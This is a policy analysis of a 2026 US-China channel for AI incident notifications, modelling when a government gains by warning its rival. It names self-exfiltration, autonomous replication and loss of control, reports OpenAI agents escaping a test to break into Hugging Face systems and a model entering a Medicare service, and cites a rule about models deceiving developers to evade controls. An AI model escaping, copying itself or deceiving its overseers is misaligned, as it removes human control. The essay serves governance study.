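# Which AI Failures Would Rival Governments Want to Report to Each Other at Once?

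## AI incidents and the US-China agreement to report them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, settled on roughly this definition in 2024. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Companies and officials often use "incident" more loosely to include near misses, in which an AI system did something dangerous but somebody stopped it before it did serious harm.

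In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. When a dangerous failure begins in one country or in its companies' systems, that country's government (the source state) has to decide whether to warn a rival (the receiving state), which might use the warning to protect itself or to gain an advantage. Governments have faced this problem before with reactors, epidemics and computer viruses. Neither government will want to report everything. The practical question is which kinds of failure both would want reported, whichever of them had the accident, through an immediate private warning about the specific incident (a notification).

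Five kinds of failure are the main candidates:

- Self-exfiltration is an AI model moving a copy of its own weights out of its developer's control. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. A coding agent inside a laboratory might, for example, upload the files to a rented server abroad.
- Autonomous replication is an AI model making and running further copies of itself on other computers without human help, as when a copy on that rented server earns money online and pays for ten more servers.
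- A biological uplift discovery is a finding that an AI system gives people extra ability to make a biological weapon. Testers might learn, say, that a model already on sale can talk a novice through a laboratory step that used to need a trained virologist.
- Cyber spillover is harm to computer systems beyond the intended targets of an AI agent or cyber tool: an agent in a hacking exercise leaves the practice network and breaks into a hospital's records in another country.
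- A military malfunction is an AI-enabled weapon or warning system acting in a way its operators did not intend, for instance a drone that crosses a border and fires without an order.

The classes overlap. Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication can both amount to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. An escaped model that spreads by breaking into foreign computers is also a case of cyber spillover. The biological class differs from the others because nothing has to go wrong in the ordinary sense. Someone has learned something that is an information hazard, meaning true information that helps whoever has it cause harm.

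### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and then held no more for over two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

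The gap began to close when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Beijing did not confirm the plan until 19 May, and used milder terms. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, and spoke of development and governance without mentioning protocols or warnings. The motives behind the talks came into dispute over the summer. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that China was pulling ahead.

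Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead economic negotiator, in New York a few days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The American side proposed the alert system, which Bessent called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the same consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges".

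The announcement of the agreement came late in the visit. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". Shortly before midnight Washington time that day, the White House announced one in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Beijing released its own list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day, with AI as the seventh item.

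The two texts are close enough that negotiators must have worked from a common draft. Each gives three sentences to the arrangement, and each has the governments agreeing "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small but worth having in view:

| | White House text | Chinese text in English |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
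| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally use the term only for systems that far exceed human ability, and a lawyer who read the White House text in that sense could argue that it covers no incident involving a less capable model. Neither government has argued this. Both texts also use the word "next" for the coming exchange, which suggests that each side counts the New York talks as an earlier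 one.

The Chinese-language original, CCTV News's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the plain word *shijian*, "event" or "incident". Chinese emergency law has a narrower term, *tufa shijian*, for sudden events that cause or may cause serious social harm and call for an emergency response. Officials sort these events into four grades of severity. The drafters may have left out the legal term simply to keep the sentence short, but including it would have given the channel a severity scale that at least one side already uses.

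In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. One purpose, he said, was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump's support has been qualified. At the September meeting, he expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he was concerned about American leadership in the technology.

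Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum gathered on 18 and 19 November. They also held the first three-way summit of the United States, China and Russia there with Vladimir Putin, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. But by 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange due that month, and as of early December neither appears to have confirmed that it took place. Governments usually like to publicise such talks, so the silence is some evidence that the exchange was delayed or reduced to a few minutes of the leaders' own meeting. There is also no public sign that either side has used the incident channel, but this is weaker evidence because a private warning need leave no public trace.

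### What the published texts leave open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The largest gap is the threshold for reporting, and American officials have changed how they describe it. In September Bessent proposed notification of incidents that could affect national security. The agreed text has no such qualifier and, read literally, would cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. By November Bessent was referring to "serious" incidents, again without defining them.

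Bessent's account of the channel, in which each government would report incidents involving its own models, is ambiguous in a second way. It is clear who would report an incident involving an American model on an American company's servers. But several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a criminal group in a third country could cause an incident with one without anybody in Beijing knowing. It is unclear from the published remarks whether China would then have to warn Washington, or whether Washington would have to warn China if American investigators noticed first.

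Bessent has promised swift notice, but nobody has said how many hours that means. A single deadline would fit some failures badly, because an escaped model could copy itself in minutes, while a finding about biological uplift might stay useful to the receiving state for weeks.

Staffing determines who reads the message first. In the 2024 talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania took the lead, with support from the technology and internet ministries, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the Americans. In 2026 the negotiators were economic officials. A third option is a computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives and passes on warnings about computer security incidents. CERT engineers could start blocking hostile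 addresses within the hour, while diplomats would be slower to deal with the servers but better placed to judge whether the message was sincere.

Military malfunctions may fall outside the AI channel. The last item on Xinhua's list is a separate commitment by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI-guided Chinese drone strayed into an American ship's path, officers would presumably turn to that arrangement first. The texts do not connect the memorandum to the AI channel.

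### What a government knows

A government can report only the failures it knows about, and private companies build and run most of the leading AI systems. A company would first have to discover a failure and report it to a public authority before the government could notify another country. These steps can take a long time. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

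Legislators in several places have begun to set deadlines for the second step:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable public safety authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
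| The EU's AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Internet regulators, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators |

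The definitions of a reportable incident are more informative than the deadlines. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its "critical safety incidents" include the theft or escape of model weights, and loss of control of a model, only if death or bodily injury results. If a model copied itself to a foreign server without hurting anyone, SB 53 would require its developer to report the escape only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Californian law might therefore never require anyone to report an escape that a rival government would want to hear about on the first day.

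Another problem is that American developers' reports go to the state governments of California and New York, while the federal government would have to send any notification to China. No general federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents to the federal government, and California's emergency office may forward the reports it receives but is not required to. The voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have had with the Commerce Department since 2024 partly fill this gap, and intelligence agencies may learn of incidents on their own. Still, an American company that follows the European code would have to report a self-exfiltration to the EU within five days, whereas California's ordinary deadline is 15 days for the incidents that SB 53 does cover.

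China's reporting rules look stronger on paper. A Chinese network operator has four hours to report an incident that regulators class as "relatively major" or worse, and for the most serious incidents the provincial regulator has one more hour to inform the national one. These rules cover damage to networks and data, so they would apply to an AI agent that broke into a power company, but probably not to an AI laboratory's finding that its model could help make a pathogen. The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 is broader and names AI security among the risks for which officials must prepare. However, it is a plan for government bodies and sets no reporting deadline for AI developers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how promptly Chinese companies report in practice.

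### Who hears the warning

The September agreement covers only private warnings to the rival government. A source state could also warn all states or the public, and its choice of audience affects what it can safely disclose. A private notification can include technical details such as the addresses of infected servers or the signature of an escaped model's files. It also lets the receiving state act before markets and newspapers react. However, it doesn't warn other countries, which may well own the infected servers.

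China says it prefers a wider forum. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new channel looked more like the American idea of AI governance, limited to safety and to alerts between particular parties, than like the broad multilateral approach China had favoured. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep in contact with the United States through their dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The two positions are compatible so long as the bilateral channel carries warnings and the UN discusses rules. They would conflict in an emergency, when Beijing or Washington would have to decide whether to warn a third country with infected servers at the same time as it warned the other.

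Domestic law informs the public less directly than it informs other audiences. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Companies may disclose incidents much sooner, as OpenAI did with the Medicare intrusion. Once a company has published, a government's private warning can add only what the company left out.

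## When a government gains by warning its rival

Suppose a government has learned of a dangerous AI failure at home, no company has published anything about it, and the rival does not yet know. The government can warn its rival privately or keep quiet, and either choice may harm its interests.

If the source state keeps quiet, the failure may go on doing damage that the rival could have helped to stop, for example by disconnecting servers on its own territory. The rival may also mistake the effects for an attack and respond in kind, or learn the truth later and punish the source state for hiding it. But a warning reveals something about the source state's technology or weaknesses, and may bring a punishment, such as sanctions or public humiliation, that the state would have escaped by staying silent.

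It helps to give each of these quantities a letter:

- L is the loss the source state itself expects from the failure if the rival does nothing.
- r is the share of that loss, between 0 and 1, that the rival's prompt action would avert.
- M is the expected cost of the rival's mistaking the accident for an attack.
- d is the chance that the rival finds out anyway.
- P is the penalty the source state then pays for having hidden the failure.
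- V is the value of what the message gives away.
- S is the punishment for speaking up.

The source state gains by warning at once if

L·r + M + d·P > V + S

The left side is the downside of silence and the right side is the downside of warning. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the inequality is mainly useful for seeing which of them decides a case. L covers only the source state's own losses. If an AI agent wrecks hospital records in the rival country and does no damage at home, L is close to zero, and the argument for a warning depends on M and d·P.

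### Three cases

All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Failure | Cost of silence | Cost of warning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model replicating on servers in several countries | 100 × 0.4 + 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 61 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Warn |
| An escape attempt that engineers stop inside the laboratory | 0 + 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Stay silent |
| A failure in the country that leads in AI | 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Stay silent |
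| The same failure in the country that follows | 30 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Warn |

A government clearly gains by warning its rival about the replicating model. Many of the infected servers are in the rival's country, so the rival can avert 40% of the loss, and it will probably notice the copies whether or not anyone warns it. With everything else unchanged, the government would still gain as long as the rival could avert more than 4% of the loss.

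The escape attempt is a near miss. No copy left the building, so the rival has nothing to shut down or mistake for an attack, and it has only a 10% chance of hearing about the episode. Even if discovery were certain, the source state's expected loss from silence would rise only to 20, less than the 25 it would lose by reporting. A promise not to punish it wouldn't be enough to change its decision, because it would still lose 15 from what the message gives away. The rival could learn from the near miss and so avoid an accident that would hurt both countries, but that benefit arrives slowly and would be almost as large if the report came next month.

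In the third case the two countries have the same reasons to warn, but a description of the failure is worth more to the follower than to the leader, because it may show how a better model works. One reason a leading state may refuse to cooperate on safety research is that its rival might improve its own systems relative to the leader's (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Removing the punishment would only bring the leader to a tie, 30 against 30. Leaving out the most revealing details could do more, since the leader gains by warning once V falls below 20. Leaders do sometimes share, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock against unauthorised nuclear detonation in the early 1960s (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025). The design was simple enough to explain without revealing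 much about the weapons.

The inequality is somewhat biased towards silence, because it counts all of V and S as losses from warning. A rival that finds out anyway will learn some of the same secrets and may impose some of the same punishment. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue similarly about intelligence in *Secrets in Global Governance*, where they say that a disclosure does little harm if the sensitive part would have come out regardless. For the replicating model, where discovery is 80% likely, the true loss from warning could be as low as 5.

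### Swapping the roles

A rule for reporting has to work whichever country has the accident. The role-swap test checks this by recalculating the inequality with the failure moved to the other country and everything else unchanged. Incentives match only if, in both calculations, the source state gains by warning at once and the receiving state does better by acting on the warning than by exploiting it. The replicating model passes if both countries are similarly exposed to it. The failure in the third case does not pass, although one of the two governments would report it.

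Arthur Stein, another political scientist, describes a similar choice between rules in the book *Why Nations Cooperate*. Two cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, and neither driver wants to wait. One rule might let Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, so that the same drivers win every time. Another might give priority to the car on the right, which favours each driver about half the time. A duty to warn that falls on whichever country had the accident is, as written, like the second rule, but it works like the first if the leader always has a good reason to stay silent. The follower might go on warning anyway, since it gains from each warning, but it would have good reason to complain, and the leader would have little reason to change.

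The receiving state's wishes do little to narrow down which failures both governments would want reported, because a government nearly always wants to hear about a rival's failures. It can ignore a warning it distrusts, and an early warning gives it more time to act. Many false alarms would waste engineers' time, and a minister who has received a warning may have to answer for doing nothing about it, but these drawbacks are modest. Each government would therefore like to hear about all the other's failures, including laboratory near misses that neither would report. Negotiators can sincerely ask for a broad duty to report while expecting their own side to report sparingly, and this may be one reason the September agreement sets no threshold. The receiving state may also want warnings partly so that it can exploit them, which is what the source state fears.

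### Warnings that need no enforcement

The difference between the replicating model and the near miss matches a distinction in Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), a paper on why self-interested states agree to common rules. In a dilemma of common interests, two states that each act for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The standard example is the prisoners' dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a dilemma of common aversions, both states want to avoid some outcome but may reach it by accident unless they coordinate, like the drivers at the crossroads. The drivers need only a convention, since anyone who ignores it risks a crash, while states in a prisoners' dilemma need a definition of cheating and a way to detect it.

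Near misses can easily produce a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose each country has one near miss. As in the second case, reporting it leaves the sender 23 worse off than silence, and the receiver learns lessons worth 35. If both report, each gains 12. If neither does, each gets nothing. If only one reports, it loses 23 and the other gains 35. Each government therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, although both would prefer an exchange to mutual silence. According to Stein, each would need to spot the other's cheating immediately to sustain the exchange, but a near miss in a closed laboratory is among the hardest events for an outsider to detect.

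Repeated dealings might encourage governments to report accidents, because one that hides them could lose the reports it would otherwise have received. Stein doubted that this often works between states, because the stakes are so high that they usually fear exploitation too much to cooperate. That objection is weaker for near misses, which are frequent and individually minor, but hidden ones would still be hard to detect.

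For Stein, a rule enforces itself only when breaking it immediately hurts the state through its own action, without others retaliating. L·r is a loss of this kind, since a silent government leaves copies of the model running that its rival could have removed. The fear of discovery is different, because the rival has to find out and then choose to punish. For the replicating model, L·r is 40, which by itself is more than the government would lose by warning. This is close to what Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, calls harmony, in which each side's pursuit of its own interests already serves the other's and neither has to adjust. An agreement can still help with practical matters, such as whom to call and what to put in the message. Stein compares such arrangements to extradition treaties, which mainly assure states that others will behave predictably.

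The comparison is limited because Stein's players know they are in a game, whereas a state that would receive a warning may not know that anything has happened. A shared fear is also weaker evidence of matching incentives than it seems. Herders who share a pasture all dislike seeing it ruined, but Stein treats overgrazing as a prisoners' dilemma because each would still rather graze freely while the others hold back. Similarly, Washington and Beijing may both fear a runaway model, but each may still prefer to hide its own.

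### When silence looks suspicious

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding bad news is futile. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers will expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year. *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the reasoning. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience concludes that every silent firm has worse news. The firm with the second-best news then gains by disclosing too, and so on until practically every firm has disclosed. If the argument applied to AI accidents, a government with a clean record would prove it, and its rival would take silence to mean that an accident had happened.

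The argument applies poorly to governments. It assumes that the audience knows the sender has the information, but a government may not know about accidents at its own companies. It also assumes that disclosure is truthful and has no downside, whereas a government that sends a warning incurs V and S. The largest difference is that a government cannot easily prove that nothing has happened. A car dealer can show a buyer a sound engine, but no document can show that every laboratory in a country went a month without an accident. *Silence is Safest* adds the condition that the sender knows what the audience wants to hear. A government using the new channel may not know this, because its message might reach some officials who want the dialogue to work and others who are looking for grounds for new export controls.

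*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) is a better guide. It models a firm that may be hiding bad news. Outsiders may discover the news at any moment, and the firm then pays a fine if it had kept quiet. The expected cost of hiding is the rate of discovery multiplied by the size of the fine, much like d·P. If investors expect a firm in trouble to admit it, they take silence as a good sign and the share price rises. But a firm in trouble can stay silent too, so bad news comes out only some of the time. When Marinovic and Varas add a whistle-blower who must spend money to investigate, some concealment survives however large the fine, probably because nobody would pay to investigate if no firm hid anything.

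The result is somewhat less bleak between states, because intelligence agencies watch rivals' laboratories for other reasons and would keep looking even if every government were honest. But a high chance of discovery does not guarantee a high chance of punishment. GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered withheld safety data on a diabetes drug, and no court can impose such a fine on China or the United States. The rival has to impose the penalty itself, and it may hesitate if it learned of the accident by spying. Carnegie and Carson call this kind of problem a disclosure dilemma, in which revealing what a state knows would help to enforce a rule but would also let others adapt in ways that hurt that state. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding an escape that it had discovered through an intercepted call, Chinese officials would change how they communicate.

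### How much to put in the message

V depends largely on what the source state writes. A warning with no details is safe to send but gives the rival little to act on. Each added detail tends to raise both r and V, though not at the same rate. Here is the replicating model again, with three possible messages and illustrative values for each:

| Message | r | V | Cost of silence | Cost of warning | Net gain |
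|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A model is loose" | 0.1 | 2 | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| The addresses of infected servers and a signature of the model's files | 0.4 | 15 | 61 | 25 | 36 |
| A full account of the model and how it got out | 0.45 | 60 | 66 | 70 | −4 |

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find the same tension in disarmament. In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other wants to check that it has not. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or arm in response, than keep the deal. A deal that relies on inspections or voluntary reports is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They also warn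 that voluntary reports can let others infer things the reporting state never meant to disclose.

The trade-off is worst, they argue, where a state keeps other secrets near what is being inspected, where the restricted activity resembles ordinary civilian work, and where the government is generally closed. These conditions fit advanced AI laboratories fairly well, especially those in China. But a state that sends a warning, unlike one that accepts an inspection, chooses what to disclose and does not have to let anyone into the building. The trade-off is therefore milder for a message about one failure than it was for most arms treaties. It would return in full if the two governments tried to verify that they were reporting every failure, because they would need access to each other's laboratories.

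Better technology may not make warnings easier. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage. For incident warnings, this could raise both d, because the rival is more likely to notice an accident, and V, because its analysts can deduce more from a few details.

Some of what a warning gives away may belong to companies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, warns that companies may tell their own government less if they think it shares their secrets too widely. A government that sends its rival a company's data could therefore learn less from its own companies later, and V should include that loss too. The paper also notes that methods for drawing dangerous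 abilities out of a model can help people misuse one.

A government can limit the damage by telling an international body that can keep a secret. Carnegie and Carson proposed this for intelligence about nuclear violations in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). It works when the body can act on what it learns. This is harder with a replicating model, because someone in the receiving state has to disconnect the servers and must know which ones they are. The proposal fits better when the receiving state notices an accident first and wants to raise it without exposing its spies.

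### Protection from punishment

S is the term that governments could most easily reduce by agreement. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reviewed systems for reporting accidents in medicine, transport and computer security. They cite evidence that compliance is low even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that such systems may work better for "common interest risks", which reporters want others to know about, or when a legal safe harbour protects those who report.

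The conclusion is useful, but it rests on domestic systems in which a regulator can compel companies to report and promise them leniency. No regulator has these powers over two rival governments. Only the receiving state can offer the source state a safe harbour, for example by promising not to impose sanctions over an accident it learned of through the channel, and a later administration could break that promise. The phrase "common interest" also leaves unclear which risks it covers, so one still has to work out for each failure whether the party with the bad news gains by sharing it.

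Keeping the message private also reduces S, since fewer people can demand a response. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of nuclear non-proliferation, that publicising violations often weakens the rules because it reveals how common violations are and makes other states feel more threatened. Similarly, if every warning about an AI accident were publicised, each side might conclude that the other had lost control of its laboratories and was too dangerous to work with.

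### Immediately or eventually

Even when a government gains by warning its rival, it may gain more by waiting a day to do so. The loss grows with delay, but the first reports of an accident are often wrong, and a false alarm also does harm.

Suppose engineers see signs that a model has escaped and could confirm or rule it out within a day. This example uses the values for the replicating model and assumes that one day of silence changes neither the chance of discovery nor the risk of misunderstanding. If the escape is real, waiting reduces r from 0.4 to 0.1, and the source state loses 30. If the alarm is false, the state loses 25 by sending an immediate warning, plus perhaps 5 in credibility. The two losses are equal, so the government should warn at once only if it thinks the escape is more likely than not. If the failure instead spreads slowly and r falls only to 0.38 in a day, the loss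 from waiting is 2, and the government would have to be about 94% sure the escape was real before an immediate warning made sense.

Officials may also have less respectable reasons to wait. Marinovic and Varas describe earlier work on company disclosure in which managers withhold bad news because some public event might make an admission unnecessary. An official could likewise hope that the escaped model will crash by itself, or that the rival will blame a criminal gang.

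The receiving state also has reason to want fewer reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that overly broad criteria in other fields risked burying important reports among unimportant ones, and they recommend starting with a narrow set of harms. A duty to report every suspicion within the hour could have the same effect, and engineers who have shut down servers for three false alarms will respond more slowly to the fourth alarm. The source state can reduce the problem by sending a short alert first and adding details once its engineers have confirmed them. This keeps V low while the facts are uncertain but has much less effect on S, because a government that withdraws the alert has still admitted that it thought it had lost a model.

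## Three views of which failures rivals would report

People who write about the new channel disagree about how much a government gains or loses by warning its rival, though they rarely put numbers on it. Some think that an AI system outside human control would threaten every government, so whichever country had the accident would want to report it. Others would have governments start by reporting only misuse by criminals and terrorists, along with technical facts that reveal little. Sceptics expect each government to stay silent when it can and to use the channel to win concessions on other matters.

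Few of them have asked exactly which failures a government would report at once. Most were arguing about whether the two countries should discuss AI risk at all, so readers often have to infer their views on immediate warnings from the reasons they gave.

### A shared fear of losing control

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the September talks. The paper bases its case on self-interest, arguing that the two governments do not have to trust each other as long as both understand how much they would lose if advanced AI escaped human control. For Beijing, the stake is the Communist Party's hold on power. The party has gone to great lengths to suppress threats to its rule, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could be another. Party leaders probably worry less about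 Chinese laboratories, which they believe they can manage, than about an American company that rushes out a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors.

The think tank therefore recommends an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It also suggests American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models.

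This explains why Beijing would want to receive warnings better than it explains why Beijing would send them. If party leaders believe that Chinese laboratories are under control, reporting an escape from one would show Washington that they were wrong. The Hugging Face briefing would be an easy first step for the Americans because OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, so their willingness to give it would be weak evidence of how they would treat an accident that nobody had heard of.

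Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, adds that some AI dangers have no hostile state behind them. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that nuclear arms control dealt mainly with states threatening each other, whereas a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its creators did not intend, could do grievous harm to people everywhere. He also says Beijing is slow to agree to even easy things. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. A statement of principle gives away no secrets, so agreeing to one is much easier than reporting an accident.

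Scientists from the two countries have reached agreement faster. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring leading AI researchers together to discuss extreme risks, and have met in Beijing and Shanghai, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Participants warned in a 2024 joint statement in Beijing that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quoted the statement in support of a hotline for both civilian and military AI. One model for the hotline was a 1971 agreement that committed Washington and Moscow to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents. Ruhl also imagined China learning that an AI system built in a third country had begun to amass resources on the world's stock markets. Beijing would then have no accident of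 its own to hide, so it would lose much less by calling Washington.

Chinese leaders have adopted some of the same language. Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July speech in Shanghai to AI safety, according to Xiao, and called for early warning and emergency response systems and for keeping AI "always under human control". He has also named "technological loss of control" (技术失控, *jishu shikong*) as a concern. In September Beijing released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether AI could exceed human control, as Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

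The two governments may use the same words for different fears. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers define loss of control in many ways. China's early AI regulations focused on how AI creates and spreads information online, as Sheehan explained in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). An official who spent years enforcing them might apply *shikong* (loss of control) to a chatbot that spreads rumours as readily as to a model that escapes its laboratory. Unless the two governments agree on a definition, both could promise to report every loss of control and still expect different reports.

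Chinese scholars also stress the danger of misunderstanding. Xiao warns that a government may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack and may retaliate for an accident. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, where Xiao works, lists this among the underappreciated dangers of AI. The risk of mistaken retaliation is mainly a reason to report failures that look like attacks, such as an agent breaking into foreign servers. It hardly applies to a copied model that sits unnoticed on a foreign server.

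In April, the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren argued in Shanghai and Beijing for joint work on loss of control, and they came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. Their *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) maintains that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists four dangers that worry the major powers: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. But it calls the last the most debated and the hardest to define.

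### The IAPS proposals

After the May summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published Elmgren and Koh's provisional recommendations for how a warning channel might operate. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an AI incident as a single event in which the "malfunction, compromise, misuse, or unexpected behavior" of an AI system endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance. In one of the paper's examples of an incident, criminals steal a leading model's weights and copies spread across the world's networks.

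The channel would be voluntary, connect only the two governments, and carry only technical facts about incidents. Elmgren and Koh chose the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. Civilians would run both ends, since military channels are more likely to close during a political quarrel. They suggest the State Department for the American end, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. The Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, could run the Chinese end. Officials would also exchange routine messages so that the channel still worked when they needed it.

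A three-tier framework would govern when the two governments use the channel and how it operates in each case. It draws on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, makes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. General information about a threat can wait for the next scheduled meeting, but a notification about a specific event may lose most of its value overnight, and a response requires the other government to act. An agreement that treated all three alike would either make routine exchanges needlessly urgent or delay action on real emergencies.

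Elmgren and Koh exclude clearly adversarial incidents that investigators attribute to a state. They also rule out using the channel to argue about who was responsible or to exchange intelligence. These limits make sense because states would soon stop using a channel full of accusations to send warnings. But a message from the source state is most useful in the first hours after an intrusion, when the receiving state may well suspect an attack. The exclusion of adversarial incidents therefore has to depend on what the source state knows about its own systems, regardless of what the receiving state suspects.

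An intelligence agency's own hacking tool is a harder case. If an AI agent built to spy on one foreign ministry spread to hospitals in several countries, the proposal would include the spread as an unintended effect across borders but exclude the original operation as a hostile act by a state. The government could not explain the accident without admitting to the espionage.

The definition also leaves out more candidate failures than it seems to. An escape attempt that engineers stop inside a laboratory needs no large-scale response, and a test showing that a model can help people make a pathogen does not need one at first. If a model copies itself to one foreign server and does nothing further, officials would have to decide whether the copy already endangers anyone.

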